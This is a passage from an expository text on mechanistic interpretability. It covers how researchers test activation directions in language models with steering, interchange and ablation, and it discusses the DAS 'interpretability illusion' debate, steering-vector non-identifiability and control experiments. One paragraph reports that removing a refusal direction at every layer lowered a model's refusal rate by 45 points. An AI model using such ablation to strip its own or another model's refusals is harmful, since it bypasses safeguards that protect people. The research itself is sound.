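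Che and Li found a similar gap in Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model 400 questions about unfamiliar people, places and works, and steered it with a sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to unfamiliar names. Steering raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33 to 79 per cent. It pushed the feature far beyond its natural range at every token from the name to the end of the prompt.

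They then changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it to a high but natural value raised the rate by 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Setting it to the value that steering reaches raised the rate by 12 points. The comparison at a single token is fairer and suggests that most of steering's 46-point effect came from editing the other tokens.

### Sufficient or necessary

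Che and Li also computed mean differences between familiar and unfamiliar names and tested them by interchange. For comparison, they tested 147 features that an earlier study had linked to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model.

| What the interchange changes | Model | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Unfamiliar-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Mean difference | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
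| Mean difference | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Agreement features | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The agreement features pass both tests. Llama's mean difference is nearly sufficient but hardly necessary, while Gemma's is more necessary than sufficient.

Two simple networks would produce these patterns. Suppose $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 1 for unfamiliar names and 0 for familiar ones. If the network declines to answer when either coordinate is 1, installing $h_1 = 1$ for a familiar name makes it decline, but removing $h_1$ for an unfamiliar name has no effect because $h_2$ is still 1. If it declines only when both are 1, installing $h_1$ for a familiar name has no effect, but removing it for an unfamiliar name makes the network answer. Che and Li don't establish that Llama and Gemma work like this. Llama's later layers may instead compensate for the removal, as earlier ablation studies have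 found in other cases.

A researcher who wants to switch off a behaviour needs a direction that passes a necessity check, and the most accurate probe's direction may fail it. In the earlier example, a concept and a confound agree on 90 per cent of inputs. If the network uses only the concept's coordinate, ablating the least-squares probe's direction lowers the network's accuracy from 84 to 69 per cent. Ablating the mean difference, which is a less accurate detector than the probe, lowers it to 47 per cent, which is about chance.

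The result of a necessity check also depends on where the researcher intervenes. Che and Li tested a mean-difference direction for refusal on 100 prompts. Installing it at one layer and token raised the refusal rate by 29 points. Removing it there lowered the rate by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered the rate by 45. A weak effect at one location is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't use the direction at all.

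### An interchange that creates its own route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a direction that seems to pass these tests even though the network doesn't use it. Their example is a network with one input, $x$, and three hidden coordinates:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad F(h) = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first coordinate varies with the input but does not affect the output. Changing the second would change the output, but it is always 0. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

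An interchange along $(1,1,0)$ from $x=1$ into $x=-1$ starts with the source activation $(1,0,1)$ and the base activation $(-1,0,-1)$. Matching the source's projection moves the base by $(1,1,0)$, to $(0,1,-1)$. Because the two activations differ in $h_1$, this changes $h_2$ from 0 to 1, and the output becomes $2 \times 1 - 1 = 1$. An interchange along $h_3$, the coordinate that actually carries the input, gives the same output.

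Ablation doesn't expose the problem. Deleting the component along $(1,1,0)$ turns $(x,0,x)$ into $(x/2,\,-x/2,\,x)$, which gives an output of 0 for every input, so the direction appears both sufficient and necessary. The direction also predicts $x$ perfectly, so a probe wouldn't reveal the problem either.

The interchange copies a projection that occurs naturally, but no input produces the activation $(0,1,-1)$. Interventions in practice often produce unnatural activations too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined interventions with mean differences, sparse autoencoders and DAS, and in each case the altered activations were further from natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

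Makelov and colleagues then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". To do this, the model keeps track of which name came first. They used DAS to find a direction for name order in the hidden units of the feed-forward block in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. They also used DAS to find one in the main activation after layer 8, which collects the output of every block so far.

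The table shows the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that each interchange removed. A value above 100 means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Interchange | Feed-forward block | Main activation |
|---|---:|---:|
| DAS direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| DAS direction without the part later weights ignore | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Whole activation | $-8$ | 123.6 |

In the feed-forward block, one direction had a much larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. We would expect this if the direction combined something like $h_1$ with something like $h_2$. The block has many dimensions available for such a combination, because its output weights map at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions to zero. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

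The main activation showed no sign of the problem. In that column, the ignored part is what three attention heads important to the task don't read, which only approximates what all later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues argue that the main activation is a safer place to intervene because everything later layers read from that token position passes through it. Emneby and colleagues also used the main activation when they compared probes with DAS in Llama 2, so this problem is less likely to affect their comparisons.

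### A reply from the inventors of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and the test for it. In the three-coordinate network, they remove from $h_3$ the part that does not affect the output, which leaves $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$. By their calculation, an interchange along the remaining vector has only 20 per cent of the original effect, so the test would reject the one direction that everyone accepts.

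However, this figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, the interchange has its full effect and $h_3$ passes, but so does $(1,1,0)$. The network has only one output, so the part of any direction that affects the output lies along $(0,2,1)$. The test therefore can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one in this network. Wu and colleagues are right that it is unreliable here, though for a different reason.

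They also argue that the network can be described in more than one way. Its output $x$ can be written as $x - x + x$, which gives two copies of the input to find instead of one. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden coordinates could make $(1,1,0)$ take the role of $h_3$, but they think a similar rotation is implausible in GPT-2 because it would have to mix the feed-forward block with the main activation.

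The two groups also interpret the size of the effect differently. The interchange in the feed-forward block made GPT-2 choose the wrong name 4.2 per cent of the time, compared with 74.8 per cent for the main activation. Wu and colleagues regard 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components contribute to this task, so removing nearly half of the model's preference for the correct name is a large effect for one of them.

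The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Wu and colleagues also found the order of the names in the main activation (70 per cent) and almost nothing in the feed-forward block (4 per cent) when they repeated the search. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both their reply and the 2024 conference version of the paper it criticises.

A direction found with DAS is suspect if intervening on it has a much larger effect than intervening on the whole component that contains it. This comparison doesn't depend on how one splits the direction, but it isn't conclusive, because parts of a component might carry the same information and cancel each other out.

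### Many steering vectors for one behaviour

Suppose a model's score for formality is $h_1 + 2h_2$. Adding $(1,0)$ to an activation raises the score by 1, and so does adding $(-1,1)$, although the two vectors are 135 degrees apart. We can't tell from the score alone which of them, if either, is the model's "formality direction".

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument for a model's whole output. If the later layers are roughly linear near an activation, adding $\alpha v$ changes the output by $\alpha Jv$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. For any vector $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$,

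$$J(v+v_0) = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v+v_0$ steer the model in the same way. If one such $v_0$ exists, there are infinitely many equivalent steering vectors.

This same fact produces the illusion. Adding an ignored direction makes no difference to steering, but it can create the whole effect of an interchange because it changes what the researcher reads from the source. In the three-coordinate network, an interchange along $h_2$ alone does nothing because $h_2$ never varies. Adding $h_1$, which the output ignores, makes the interchange work.

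The proof is sound, but its main assumption may not hold exactly. The Jacobian changes across contexts, so $v_0$ would have to lie in the Jacobian's null space in every context. Such a vector need not exist, because a language model has more output scores than activation coordinates.

Venkatesh and Kurapath support the assumption by measuring how activations vary over 200 prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, they find appreciable variation in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions. But 200 activations can't vary around their mean in more than 199 dimensions, and low variance doesn't imply low influence. In the example above, $h_2$ has no variance but has the largest weight in the network. Shafran and Geva's gradient measurements are better evidence that most directions have little effect, at least within any one context.

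The experiments support a weaker claim. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors at right angles to steering vectors for five traits, including formality and sentiment, and scored the resulting text with classifiers. The scores differed by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The random vectors still changed the model's full output a good deal. Adding one as long as the steering vector moved Qwen's next-token scores 85 to 105 per cent as far as steering did, and Llama's 54 to 84 per cent as far. The random vectors were therefore not in the Jacobian's null space, but the changes they caused had little to do with the trait.

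Another test compared mean differences with the leading principal component of the activations. Their cosine similarities ranged from $-0.54$ to 0.32, yet the trait scores were again close. Two very different vectors can have equal effects, as in the formality example, but the scores would also be close if both vectors had little effect. Comparing steered text with unsteered text therefore matters as much as comparing the two vectors.

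### Natural magnitudes

One precaution is to compare the size of an intervention with the differences between real inputs. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, did this for function vectors, which are steering vectors built from the average outputs of selected attention heads. Their prompts gave ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. In a second version, they shuffled the answers among the examples so that the task was no longer clear. They then tried to restore the correct answer by changing the activation at the last token.

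The reference intervention replaced that activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. The table shows the effects of other interventions as a share of the reference effect.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---:|---:|
| Function vector at its usual size | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
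| Activation from the correct prompt | 0.01 | $-0.02$ |

The usual function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and they had almost no effect when scaled down to that length.

In the last row, even the activation that the model produces on the correct prompt had no effect when the researchers inserted it at only one layer, so a perfect direction would also have failed the natural-size test at this site. The experiment shows that the function vectors don't work by recreating the natural activation there, but it can't show that their direction is wrong. A failed interchange is evidence against a direction only if replacing the whole activation has an effect, so it helps to check that first.

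The result also depends on how researchers write a value into the activation. For the agreement features in Pythia, Che and Li first added the features' decoder vectors in the required amounts, which reproduced 95 per cent of the natural difference. They also tried changing the activation until the encoder's outputs almost exactly equalled the target values. This second method matched the targets far more closely than the first but reproduced only 80 per cent of the difference. These results fit the earlier distinction between patterns and filters, with decoder vectors as the patterns and encoder vectors as the filters.

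### Comparison directions

Steps along random directions also change a model's output. In Shafran and Geva's four models, steps of equal length along mean differences changed the output scores 90 per cent more than random steps did, and steps along probe directions 38 per cent more. So a researcher who finds that steering with a probe changes the output should check how much a random vector of the same length changes it.

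Swapping two activations' projections onto a random direction can be too weak a control for the same swap along the tested direction. Two activations typically differ along a random direction by about $1/\sqrt{p}$ of the distance between them, where $p$ is the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, this is one sixty-fourth, so the swap hardly changes either activation. A fairer control would make a change as large as the one along the tested direction, or use a direction that carries some other concept.

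Shih and colleagues compared the function vector with several other vectors scaled to the same length. In Llama, none of the others had an effect above 0.09, compared with 0.82 for the function vector. In Qwen, the function vector had an effect of 0.54, but three other directions, including the function vector for a different task, had effects between 0.61 and 0.67. A comparison with only a random direction, which had an effect of 0.18, would have made the function vector's effect look specific to the task.

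### Testing the parts separately

Another control is to intervene on the rest of the activation. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose examples all illustrated the same relation, then corrupted the examples. Copying the original run's activations into the corrupted run within a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions restored 78.8 per cent of the lost accuracy. Copying the other 4,000 or so dimensions restored none of it. Subspaces of the same size chosen at random, or taken from other tasks, had little effect.

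This is good evidence that the subspace matters more than its size alone would explain, but testing the complement doesn't rule out the illusion. In the three-coordinate network, copying everything except the component along $(1,1,0)$ moves the base from $(-1,0,-1)$ to $(0,-1,1)$, and the output stays at $-1$. The complement looks useless even though it contains $h_3$. In a linear network, the effects of a subspace and its complement add up to the effect of the whole activation, so if an illusory direction has the full effect, its complement must have none.

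Testing $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately exposes the illusion, because neither has any effect alone. In a real network, the researcher needs a reason to split a direction one way rather than another. The output weights of a feed-forward block provide one, since they determine which part of a direction the block ignores.

### Held-out inputs and predictable consequences

DAS can overfit like any other fitted model. Wu and colleagues raise this objection to another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, to make GPT-2 XL give one answer in place of the other. Many directions could do that for one pair without working for any other. But in the experiment with names, Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects and sentence templates, and the illusory direction still had its effect.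 Testing on held-out inputs guards against overfitting, but it doesn't show which route an intervention takes through the network.

A stricter test is to predict how an edit should affect a later step of the computation. Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write down the state after each move in a series. Part of the state is a single bit that depends on the order of the moves. They estimated a small subspace for this bit from differences between average activations, then flipped the bit inside the model without changing the written text.

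If the model uses the subspace, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so 80 per cent of the time in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another, compared with about 2 per cent for edits to random subspaces of the same dimension. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the model's next state usually changed to match. A vector that only pushed the model towards one answer wouldn't produce this pattern.

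Here, the model did use a subspace computed from labels and averages. The conditions were favourable because Shih and colleagues had trained the model to write the bit at the token they edited, and the rules of the task determined the correct next state. For a concept such as sentiment, no comparable rule determines what the model should do next, so researchers have to rely more on the other controls.
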